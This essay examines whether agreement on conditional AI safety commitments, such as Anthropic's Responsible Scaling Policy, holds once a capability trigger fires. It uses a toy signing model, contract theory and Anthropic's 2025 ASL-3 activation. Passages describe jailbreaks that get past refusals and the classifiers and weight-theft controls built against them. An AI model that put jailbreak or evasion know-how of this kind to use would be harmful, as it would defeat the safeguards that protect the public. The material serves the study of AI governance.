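# Whether agreement on conditional AI commitments survives once a trigger fires

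## Conditional commitments and the claim that they need no shared forecast

An if-then commitment is a promise about an AI model that may not exist yet. A developer names a capability and the safeguards that any model with that capability would need, and promises to hold back deployment or further development if the safeguards are not ready in time. Regulators could impose the same structure by law, but most of the early examples came from companies, in published documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic announced the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

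People who work on AI disagree, often by decades, about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and some doubt that they ever will. Much of the appeal of conditional commitments was that they seemed to let all of these people sign without settling that disagreement. Here, a pessimist is a party that expects the capability soon, and an optimist is one that expects it late or never. The labels refer only to timing, not to how harmful the party thinks the capability would be. Agreement between the two may not last once the capability arrives and somebody has to pay for the safeguards.

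### Anatomy of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky worked through one such promise in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The year before, he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of these commitments. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure through his spouse to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

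His example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of them want to. A model that coached anyone through the work would greatly increase the number of people able to do it.

The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is the point at which a model could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the actor probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. He set no threshold for "catastrophic", but offered the estimated $13.8 trillion of output lost to Covid-19 as one reference point.

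Once the trigger fires, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both conditions are hard to meet. In 2024 users could get models to drop their refusals with known patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training altogether. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky took this to mean that development would likely pause as soon as warning signs appear, and this delay distinguishes the commitment from an ordinary plan to improve security.

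Somebody also has to find out whether the trigger has fired. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, and count how many of them built and released a weapon compared with a control group. Karnofsky listed substitutes from most to least relevant: laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, trials in which a human expert plays a future model over Slack so that researchers learn where novices get stuck, and question sets in chemistry and biology. Developers in 2024 mostly used question sets. Such tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the trigger, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close. Karnofsky proposed acting early, and cited Anthropic's first policy, under which the company would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training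 compute adjusted for better algorithms) and aim for a sixfold safety margin. Even so, he thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a trigger capability completely.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the organisation's earlier name, ARC Evals, had described much the same parts a year before: limits, protections, evaluation and response. It also included accountability, meaning ways for outsiders to check that a company did what it promised. METR's examples show that the response can vary widely. If a model makes bioweapons easier to build, a developer with tight security and good monitoring could go on selling it. If a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so hasten the arrival of such a model, METR thought a policy might have to include an indefinite pause.

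METR and Karnofsky also allowed for an escape clause, which lets a developer continue if a rival without equivalent safeguards is moving ahead. METR wanted any company that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and the state openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

### What the claim about consensus requires

Karnofsky wrote that adopting conditional commitments "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent". It does require the parties to agree that certain situations, if they arose, would call for certain safeguards. He suggested that people who expect the relevant capability imminently might expect important safeguards soon, while people who expect it in the distant future or never might expect little beyond running some tests. He called this a possible "appealing compromise".

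These two expectations cannot both come true. The optimist finds the promise easy to make because he does not expect to have to keep it, and if the pessimist turns out to be right, the optimist will have to do something he never planned to do. METR had argued that such policies were desirable under both high and low estimates of risk, since developers would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if the worries proved overblown. METR added the proviso that the evaluations be accurate enough, but the argument also seems to require that everybody accept the result.

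The hope behind conditional commitments is clearest in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 percent and wrote that, if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. He did not think he could build a coalition for that, but he thought several kinds of people who disagreed with him should still support RSPs. Some find the risks far off or ridiculous. Others think the risks are real and near, but expect work on security and alignment, helped by further scaling, to handle them. A third group thinks the risks are real and near but perhaps small, and cares more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. Karnofsky hoped for a wide consensus that pausing under certain conditions would be good, and for well-enforced regulation built on that consensus. He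 later gave up some of these hopes.

Little of this disagreement is about dates. A person who thinks the risks are far off disagrees with Karnofsky about the trigger probability, the chance that the capability arrives within a given period. A person who trusts safety research to keep pace, or who ranks a national lead above the danger, disagrees with him about the conditional stakes, the harm that the required response, such as a pause, would prevent once the trigger has fired. Signers can leave the trigger probability open because they will eventually see whether the capability arrives, but they may not resolve their disagreement about the conditional stakes by waiting. Karnofsky's claim therefore holds only if they already agree on those stakes, at least well enough to accept the response.

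### How far apart the forecasts are

The disagreement about timing is large, though the published dates measure it poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, put the median at 2047.

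The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes its own model of AI progress, forecasts much earlier dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's dates were slightly earlier again, and one member gave 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The group says its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the kind of delay that an if-then commitment is supposed to cause.

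A good part of the twenty-two-year gap between 2028 and 2050 arises because the two dates are for different events. A company could come to prefer its coding models to its engineers well before any system outperforms strong professionals in every desk job, and before a majority of a panel says so. Wording alone can produce gaps of this size. In the AI Impacts survey, which the Hungarian news site Portfolio described in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers answering in December 2024 put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098 as the date.

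Still, some of the disagreement remains when the forecasts concern more similar events. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw a substantial chance that developers will build AI in 2027 that can fully automate AI research or even do all digital tasks. The institute's experts gave only a one in four chance of AGI, in their sense, by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

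None of these is a forecast of a trigger. The capability in Karnofsky's example is much narrower than AGI, and someone who expects AGI in 2050 could, without contradiction, expect a model to coach a novice through weapons work next year. General timelines only loosely predict who will be an optimist about a particular commitment.

### The objections of 2023

Critics attacked the new policies within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and many of them were pessimists. Leahy and Gabe, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that too many people in AI safety believed progress towards AGI should stop at once but judged a stop infeasible, and so endorsed RSPs loudly while keeping the stronger belief quiet. They called this lying. They also thought it did practical damage, because opponents could cite the endorsements as proof that the safety community accepted further scaling, and because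 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the RSP to frame a moratorium as an extreme position. Commenters answered that backing a second-best policy is not dishonest, just as someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15. One asked whether most of the accused held the hidden belief at all.

This general charge does not fit Karnofsky, who said in *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause now if it were up to him. He also pointed out there that agreeing on some conditions for a pause is different from agreeing that they are the only ones, and that people could revise the conditions later. A pessimist who signs on that understanding expects the terms to tighten, but an optimist could sign the same text expecting them to loosen.

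In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, Soares (2023) held that no scaling of frontier systems was responsible at the time, but he saw it as a welcome first step for companies to name conditions for a pause. He objected to developers scaling by default and wanted them to stop unless they could show a need to continue.

Other critics said that the terms would never make a company stop. In the discussion under Soares's post, a commenter quoted Oliver Habryka, who argued that Anthropic's policy contained no real stopping condition, because the company had only promised to put certain safety measures in place before continuing and was confident that it could. The commenter could not imagine Anthropic wanting to continue and being unable to. Anthropic had at that point promised only to write the definitions for the next capability level later. simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling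 Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, thought the framework allowed "overselling while underdelivering". *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a review of the debate, reported Habryka's complaint that people were conflating the one policy that existed with an ideal version of it.

Defenders answered that a conditional pause is meant to work this way. A company that finishes its safeguards early never has to stop, which gives it a reason to start early. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued similarly that such policies create urgency about key protections and make a pause more likely if the protections come too slowly. A little outside evidence supported this view. The commenter who had pressed the objection conceded that a prediction market gave a 35 percent chance of Anthropic pausing for at least a month, so the bettors did not regard the terms as empty.

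I think both sides had a point, and their points lead to the same conclusion. If the pause is a penalty for late safeguards, the strength of the promise depends on who chooses the safeguards and who declares them finished. In these early policies, the developer largely did both. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave the company even more discretion, since it did not specify which safeguards each capability required and let the company decide case by case.

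### Signing and acting

Karnofsky's argument addresses whether parties can agree on a text, not whether they will act on it. Events bore him out on agreement. By September 2024, three leading developers had published detailed frameworks and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to have one. When they made these promises, the best models were, in his judgement, not close to any proposed trigger. Signing at that stage required some testing and planning, and it gave little evidence of what a company would do when the response became expensive.

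Karnofsky himself was doubtful on the second question. He wrote that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the framework would need regulation and probably international coordination.

Acting on a conditional commitment requires more of the parties than signing it did. They have to agree that the trigger has fired, keep the terms unchanged, and still consider the response worthwhile. A developer unwilling to respond can dispute the tests, rewrite the required response, invoke the escape clause or declare its existing safeguards sufficient, and in each case still claim to have kept its commitment.

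## Why people with opposed forecasts sign the same commitment

A developer that signs a conditional commitment may mean to keep it, or may sign because it expects never to have to act on it. Nobody can tell which on the day of signing. A small mathematical model helps explain why, and what a signer must believe to keep its promise once the trigger fires. The numbers are invented for illustration.

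### A model of signing

The model has five quantities:

- p is the signer's trigger probability for the period in which the commitment is in force.
- C is the compliance cost, in money, delay and lost position.
- b is the benefit that the signer sees in complying once the trigger has fired.
- s is the benefit of signing, such as goodwill from staff, customers and regulators.
- R is the penalty for reneging, such as a damaged reputation or the loss of employees.

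The variable b represents the signer's conditional stakes, but it includes only what counts in the signer's own decision. A company could believe a catastrophe would do enormous harm and still give that harm little weight, because most of it would fall on other people.

Once the trigger fires, complying costs the signer N = C − b, and reneging costs it R. It complies if R is at least N. The signer can foresee this choice, so on the day of signing it expects to pay the smaller of the two amounts, and to pay it only if the trigger fires. It signs if

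s > p × min(N, R).

An optimistic developer with s = 3, p = 0.02, C = 100, b = 20 and R = 30 thinks the safeguards would do little good even if the capability arrived. If the trigger fired, complying would leave it 80 worse off on balance, while the penalty for reneging would leave it only 30 worse off, so it would renege. At a 2 percent chance, the expected loss from that penalty is 0.6. The developer still expects to gain 2.4 from signing, so it signs.

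If b is 500 and everything else stays the same, N falls to −400, so this developer gains far more from complying than it loses. It also signs, and it complies when the trigger fires. The formula also adds 2 percent of 400, or 8, to its gain from signing, but a developer with these views would adopt the safeguards without any promise, so its real gain from signing is only the 3. Both developers gave the trigger the same 2 percent chance and signed the same text.

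Adding two pessimists, who put the trigger at 50 percent, gives four cases:

| Trigger probability | Benefit seen in complying | On the day of signing | If the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | Signs | Reneges |
| 2% | 500 | Signs | Complies |
| 50% | 20 | Refuses | Never promised anything |
| 50% | 500 | Signs | Complies |

The only party that refuses is the one that expects the trigger soon and sees little use in the response. It would face an expected penalty of 15 for a benefit of 3. A signature therefore rules out that combination of views. But with these numbers, a party that intends to renege will still sign if it thinks the trigger has less than a 10 percent chance of firing. So a signature is least informative about the signer when the trigger looks remote, as it did when the major developers made their first promises.

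Jewish law has long had a word, *asmachta*, for a conditional promise whose maker counts on never having to keep it. Such a promise is generally not binding.

### What the trigger settles and what it exposes

Suppose the trigger fires and everyone accepts that it has. Every party's p is now 1. Two developers that both put b at 500 may have argued for years over whether p was 2 percent or 50 percent, but that disagreement is now settled, and both want the safeguards regardless of who made the better forecast.

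Two developers that put b at 20 and 500 will disagree about whether to spend 100 once the trigger fires, even if they always agreed on the 2 percent chance. They already disagreed about this when they signed, but it mattered little to either of them while the trigger was unlikely to fire. The trigger therefore settles disagreement about its own probability, but disagreement about the conditional stakes remains and starts to matter.

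Signers do not have to agree about the stakes. With C at 100 and R at 30, any signer that puts b at 70 or more will comply, so a developer with b = 75 and another with b = 5,000 would both keep the promise. But the threshold rises with the cost. If the safeguards turn out to cost 200, a signer needs a b of at least 170, and the developer at 75 reneges, even though it may have signed in good faith and has not changed its mind about the danger.

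In his worked example about weapons advice, Karnofsky wrote that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, and he provisionally assumed a version whose benefits outweigh its downsides. That assumption is reasonable in a primer, but signers are likely to disagree about it. Elsewhere in the paper, he noted that some people doubt whether weighing benefits and downsides ahead of time is ever useful.

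Part of the difficulty is that b itself contains forecasts. A test may show that an AI model can coach a novice through building a weapon, but it does not show how many people would try or whether something else would stop them. Karnofsky pointed out in an appendix that strict enough controls on key materials and DNA synthesis could make such weapons infeasible to build even with expert advice. Two people could therefore agree that the trigger has fired and still disagree about how much harm the required response would prevent. Whether evidence narrows that kind of disagreement is an empirical question that the model leaves open.

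### Contracts that make use of disagreement

Teachers of negotiation recommend conditional promises to people who cannot agree on a forecast. *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives the example of a builder who insists that he can finish a room in two months and a homeowner who doubts it. The homeowner could offer a 5 percent bonus for finishing on time and charge a 5 percent penalty for delay, and neither would have to persuade the other. The article draws on the work of MIT professor Lawrence Susskind, who argues that such terms let the parties "live with" their differences and make the promise self-enforcing, because nobody has to renegotiate when something unexpected happens. The terms should also discourage bluffing, since a builder who has been honest about his schedule should be glad to accept them.

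This is close to what Karnofsky hoped for from conditional AI commitments, and it explains how parties with opposed forecasts can both expect to gain. But the builder's contract has features that a voluntary AI commitment lacks. The homeowner holds the money and has a strong incentive to claim the penalty. The calendar shows whether the builder is late, and one reader who commented on the article had also arranged for an independent inspector to judge whether the work on his own contract was finished. An AI developer makes its promise to the public, and under the early policies it largely judged its own safeguards.

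The protection against bluffing also fails. The optimist with b = 20 gladly takes the bet, because losing means paying only the penalty of 30. The article also cites a warning from Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor of law and business, that the other side may know something you don't. A developer nearly always knows more about its models and its own willingness to pay than the people it makes the promise to.

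*Speculative Contracts* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2005) treats contracts that depend on later actions as bets between parties with different prior beliefs, and interprets a menu of such contracts as one side's attempt to learn what the other believes. In the signing model, a menu could separate developers by their view of the stakes. Suppose a regulator offered a stricter version alongside the original, with a penalty of 100 and a signing benefit of 3.5. Under the stricter version, the developer with b = 20 would have to comply if the trigger fired, at an expected cost of 1.6, and would gain 1.9. It would gain 2.4 under the original terms, so it prefers those. The developer with b = 500 would get 3.5 instead of 3, so it picks the stricter version. If the regulator offers only one version, both developers sign it and the regulator can't tell which is which.

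Lending is perhaps the closest parallel, because an entrepreneur who is too sure of success will give up rights over failure for little in return. In *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, Landier and Thesmar (2006) modelled such borrowers and showed that optimists choose short-term debt while realists choose long-term debt. Short-term debt suits the optimist partly because it lets him bet on his own project, in exchange for giving the investor claims on outcomes the optimist thinks unlikely. It also lets the investor impose a change of plan, which the investor needs because, as Landier and Thesmar put it in an earlier version, an optimist underweights negative information.

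Landier and Thesmar also found that French entrepreneurs with over-optimistic expectations tended to use more short-term debt, even after controlling for the riskiness of the firm, and that these biases tended to persist over time. The link between optimism and short-term debt is a correlation, but it fits the theory.

Debt covenants work similarly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (2020) explains that when a figure such as earnings falls below an agreed threshold, control passes to the lender, who can liquidate a project against the entrepreneur's will.

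The optimistic developer resembles this borrower until the bad news arrives. The lender then takes control from the borrower, whereas a voluntary commitment leaves the developer in charge, perhaps with the same bias that made the promise seem like a small sacrifice. The lending literature helps explain why an optimist would sign, but it gives little reason to expect him to keep the commitment when nobody else can make him.

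Still, putting the condition in writing may have some value even without enforcement. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013) argue that a clause covering an event gives the parties a reference point, which leaves them less to argue about if the event occurs. They also argue that it can hinder negotiation over events the clause does not cover. A framework that specifies a response to biological weapons might make that response easier to demand, and make it harder to agree on what to do about a danger that nobody listed.

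### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Philosophers and welfare economists have asked how much an agreement is worth when the parties reach it for conflicting reasons. They usually start from the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, an impartial observer should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objected that the principle ignores people's reasons. He called a shared preference "spurious unanimity" when people hold it for conflicting reasons.

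Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that their old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The rest love the old way of life and think their country is too small to attract the neighbour's businessmen, so they expect a little more convenience and no upheaval. Both groups therefore want the bridge. Mongin argued that an international organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to pay for it. He left open whether the organisation should pay, but concluded that it would have to decide for itself which group was right.

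The algebra is short. Let plan X deliver outcome c if event E happens and outcome c′ if it does not, and let plan Y do the reverse. For a person with probabilities P and utilities U, X is better than Y by

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)].

This is positive if both brackets are positive or both are negative. Someone who gives E an 80 percent chance and prefers c will choose X, and so will someone who gives E a 20 percent chance and prefers c′. They disagree about how likely E is and about which outcome they prefer, and the two disagreements cancel. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces impossibility results about combining people's preferences to this cancellation. It can happen even when everyone is rational, as Mongin assumed in the example.

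People can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary of the philosopher, illustrates this idea of his with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. A conditional AI commitment can win support in the same way. A pessimist may sign because they expect the trigger to fire and value the safeguards, while an optimist who thinks the safeguards are a waste of money may sign because they expect never to have to pay for them.

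However, Mongin was asking what an observer should conclude from an agreement, and had no theory of whether the agreement would last. In his story, the bridge stays up after one group discovers its mistake. In another version, everyone knows that the bridge will bring convenience and destroy the old way of life. The "cynics" want the destruction and put up with the convenience, while the "sentimentalists" do the reverse. Their reasons conflict as sharply as before, but no news could break up their coalition. Conflicting reasons alone therefore do not make an agreement fragile. A commitment becomes fragile when one party's support depends on the trigger not firing and somebody has to act again after it fires.

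The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended "incompletely theorized agreements," in which people accept a result while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas later recommended these to AI policy groups with different priorities. Such an agreement suits a decision that takes effect at once, as when three judges free a prisoner for three different reasons. But the signers of a conditional commitment have agreed to wording about a future action, and if that wording requires only "adequate" safeguards, they have not yet agreed on a result.

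### The no-betting test

Mongin considered a principle under which unanimity counts only if people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. That would exclude even the harmless case of two developers that value the safeguards equally and disagree only about timing. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a less demanding test. Everyone affected must prefer the deal given their actual beliefs, and there must also be at least one belief that, if they all shared it, would lead each of them to prefer the deal.

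They illustrate the difference with two trades. In the first, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one third, and they bet a dollar each. Both expect to gain, but the bet could not appeal to both if they agreed on the probability. In the second, Agnes has an idea for a company that will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at 30 percent and can afford the risk, so he supplies the million in return for half the profit. By his estimate, his expected gain is $800,000. This deal does not depend on their disagreement, because both would still accept it if they shared either Agnes's estimate or Barry's.

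Applying the test to a commitment requires a figure for what the pessimist gives up by supporting it. Leahy and Gabe complained in 2023 that endorsing RSPs weakened the case for an immediate stop, so suppose that she loses 5 in campaigning by supporting the commitment and values the response at 500. She gains if p is above 1 percent. Suppose also that a developer with b = 20 really will have to comply, at a net loss of 80. It gains if p is below 3.75 percent. The agreement passes the test because any shared belief between those two figures would justify it to both, although the pessimist actually believes 50 percent and the developer 2.

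If her support costs 50 instead, she needs p to be above 10 percent. She still signs, because she puts p at 50 percent, but no single value of p would now give both parties reason to sign, and the commitment is a bet like Ann and Bill's. If the developer will in fact renege, the pessimist gets no response however likely the trigger is, and her support rests on a mistake about the developer. Gilboa and colleagues do not address that kind of mistake, because in their model trades are always carried out as agreed in each state of the world.

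Another difficulty is that the test replaces only beliefs and leaves utilities alone, treating them as tastes that cannot be wrong. But a developer's b is partly a taste and partly a belief about how much harm the safeguards would prevent. If the test replaces that belief too, almost any commitment passes, because a developer that shared the pessimist's view of the danger would also want the safeguards. When the trigger fires, though, the developer will act on the view it holds then, which passing the test does not change.

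Gilboa and colleagues mention a stricter test, credited to Gayer, under which every party must gain according to every party's beliefs. This is much closer to what a durable commitment needs, because the optimist must ask whether he would still sign if the pessimist's forecast were correct. At 50 percent, a developer with the numbers above would sign only if b were more than 94. In a follow-up paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the original test might be too narrow for people who do not think in precise probabilities. Many signers of AI commitments probably don't, and for them a commitment may be more like a precaution than a bet.

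### Wanting out before the trigger fires

So far the developer with b = 20 has escaped cheaply by reneging. Suppose that something, perhaps a much larger penalty, would force it to comply. Signing still pays at first. Its expected cost is 2 percent of 80, or 1.6, against a benefit of 3. The gain disappears when

p = 3/80 = 3.75 percent.

If the developer's estimate rises to 5 percent, the commitment carries an expected loss of 4 and the developer would be better off without it, even though it still thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the trigger will not fire in the period. A signer held to its promise can therefore have a reason to weaken the terms long before any test comes back positive. The developer with b = 500 is never better off without the commitment.

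This calculation assumes that the benefit of signing continues for as long as the commitment stands, but some of it probably comes early, as praise after the announcement. If the developer has already received two of its three units of benefit, the remaining one is less than the expected loss of 1.6, so the developer would prefer to withdraw even though its forecast is still 2 percent. Economists call it time inconsistency when the plan that looks best at the outset stops being the best choice later, although nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the problem famous in the 1970s.

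Kydland and Prescott's work on economic policy also suggests why a developer might want to be bound. If everybody knew that b was 20 and R was 30, nobody would believe the developer's promise, and it would earn little or no goodwill. A developer that could bind itself would be believed and would come out 1.4 ahead. The analogy is imperfect because Kydland and Prescott considered a public that anticipates what the government will do, whereas the optimist who signs and later reneges gains because his audience cannot see how little he values the safeguards. His plan is also consistent, since reneging was his best choice from the start.

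### When the agreement is sound

Defenders of conditional commitments can reply that an agreement can be sound even when the parties' forecasts differ. Two neighbours who disagree about whether the river will flood this decade can both sincerely promise to leave if the water reaches a marked height, because each would want to leave if it got that high. Similarly, a commitment is sound if each side would accept the required response given its own view of the stakes.

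This reply seems right, and it requires less than Mongin's restricted principle. One company might put b above 70 because it fears a catastrophe, and another because it fears lawsuits. They do not need to share a theory of AI risk to keep the same promise. But the condition is about what each party would do after the trigger fires, and a signature alone does not show that.

Another reply is that the commitment itself may reduce the cost of compliance. Karnofsky expected companies to use their commitments as roadmaps, working out when a capability might arrive and staffing their security and safeguards teams to be ready by then. He quoted Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. In the model, if such work brought C down from 100 to 40, the developer with b = 20 would face a net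 cost of 20, which is less than the penalty, so it would comply after all.

The optimist who sees little value in the safeguards has little incentive to do this work, though. It would save him only 10, because he would comply for 20 instead of paying the penalty of 30, so at a 2 percent chance he could justify spending at most 0.2 in advance. The optimist with b = 500 would save the full 60 and could justify spending 1.2, while a pessimist with the same view of the stakes could justify 30. Unless someone else pushes for the preparation or pays for it, the developer whose compliance most depends on cheaper safeguards has the least reason to develop them early.

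## Deciding whether the trigger has fired

In practice, somebody has to infer from tests whether the trigger has fired, whereas in the signing model everybody knows once it fires. An optimist and a pessimist who used to argue about when a dangerous AI model would arrive may then argue about whether one already has. They would be disagreeing about sample sizes, grading rubrics and how well a written exam predicts what people can do in a laboratory.

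### From the capability to a verdict

Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the trigger for the third level as a model that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a bioweapon with and without Claude's help. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the method. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial at any of the six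 other developers it compared, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A sceptic can dispute every step in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A test that grades written plans doesn't measure laboratory work. The rubric defines a good plan, but someone still has to decide what score would be worrying and whether a result just below it is close enough. Developers have mostly made those choices themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides how risky a model is, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults the company's framework for not giving the criteria the group will use.

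Because most of the tests are easier than the real task, they are much better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. In an invented example, 99 percent of models with the capability would pass a certain test, and so would half of the models without it. An optimist gives a new model a 2 percent chance of having the capability, and a pessimist gives it 50 percent. If the model fails, their estimates fall to about 0.04 percent and 2 percent, and neither sees much reason to act. If it passes, the estimates rise to about 4 percent and 66 percent. Tests of this kind therefore prevented disputes while models were weak, but once models pass them, the two sides are about as far apart as they were before testing.

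### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic expected to reach this point. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below the threshold to need no new protections, but it had seen some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It decided then to apply the ASL-3 protections to its next and most advanced model, even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to have time to find their faults.

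That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. *Claude 4*, a primer that summarises the company's own account of its tests, reports that in the planning trial the control group scored 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, each give or take 13 points. The model had therefore multiplied scores by 2.53. This was below the maximum of 2.8 that Anthropic had said it would accept, but the company acted anyway because the result was too close to that limit. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 multiplied scores by 1.70, and Anthropic concluded that it did not need the new protections.

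With groups this small, the difference between 2.53 and 2.8 means very little. Within the margins of error, the model could multiply scores by as little as 1.3 (50 percent against 38) or by more than 6 (76 percent against 12). A party that wanted to find the trigger unmet could have cited the 2.53 alone.

The other evidence was also mixed. Some of Anthropic's outside testers told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail, bioweapons and bad code* quotes the company's findings that risk was "substantially increased" in some steps toward a weapon, but that both new models made critical errors, which would have stopped many people from succeeding. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7.

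Anthropic said it acted because it could no longer rule out the need for the protections. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the specific worry was that a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh, could make a far more destructive weapon with the model's help. Kaplan was not certain that Claude posed this risk.

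It is hard to say whether the trigger had fired. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the policy requires the higher standard if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. On that wording, failing to rule out the capability is itself a trigger. Yet Anthropic presented the activation as a precaution it did not know to be necessary, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if further study showed that the model did not need them. One reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* could not see how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

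Users get the same safeguards whether Anthropic concludes that its model can help a novice build a weapon or only that it cannot rule this out. But the distinction matters to anyone outside the company whom Anthropic might want to persuade, such as a government or a rival, because the first conclusion gives them a much stronger reason to act.

### What the safeguards required and what they achieved

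The deployment half of the ASL-3 standard requires a model to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful content as it appears. To train them, the company wrote down which uses it prohibits, which it clearly permits and which lie between, and generated artificial examples of each. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards on many questions, because building a weapon takes long and repeated help. They are not meant to hide single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin.

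Anthropic added slower, after-the-fact monitoring, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and a plan to patch new jailbreaks within days or weeks. It also lets vetted customers with legitimate work apply for exemptions.

The security half covers theft of the weights by non-state attackers. Anthropic counted more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out, giving the company a better chance of noticing.

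None of this required a pause. The protections took effect when the model launched, and Anthropic expected them to use moderately more computing and wrongly block some requests. Testers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it knew how to fix.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. He thinks that without the policy, Anthropic would not have achieved the resistance to jailbreaks that it did in this one area. In February 2026 he wrote that researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy required robustness, and that the policy also helped to get the cooperation of busy teams with other priorities and different views of what was dangerous. Defenders of conditional commitments had predicted this effect in 2023, but Karnofsky remains unsure that the result was worth all the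 effort. As an employee who advised on the work, he could be biased in the policy's favor, but he gave this account while arguing for a looser policy.

He was less positive about security. Some staff thought ASL-3 meant that even a skilled insider with authorised access could not steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard that did not cover such insiders, and he thought the company would probably have met it without its more ambitious measures. So staff who had all accepted the commitment disagreed about what would count as keeping it. Anthropic activated ASL-3 under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 14, after a late edit to these security terms.

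### OpenAI reaches the same verdict

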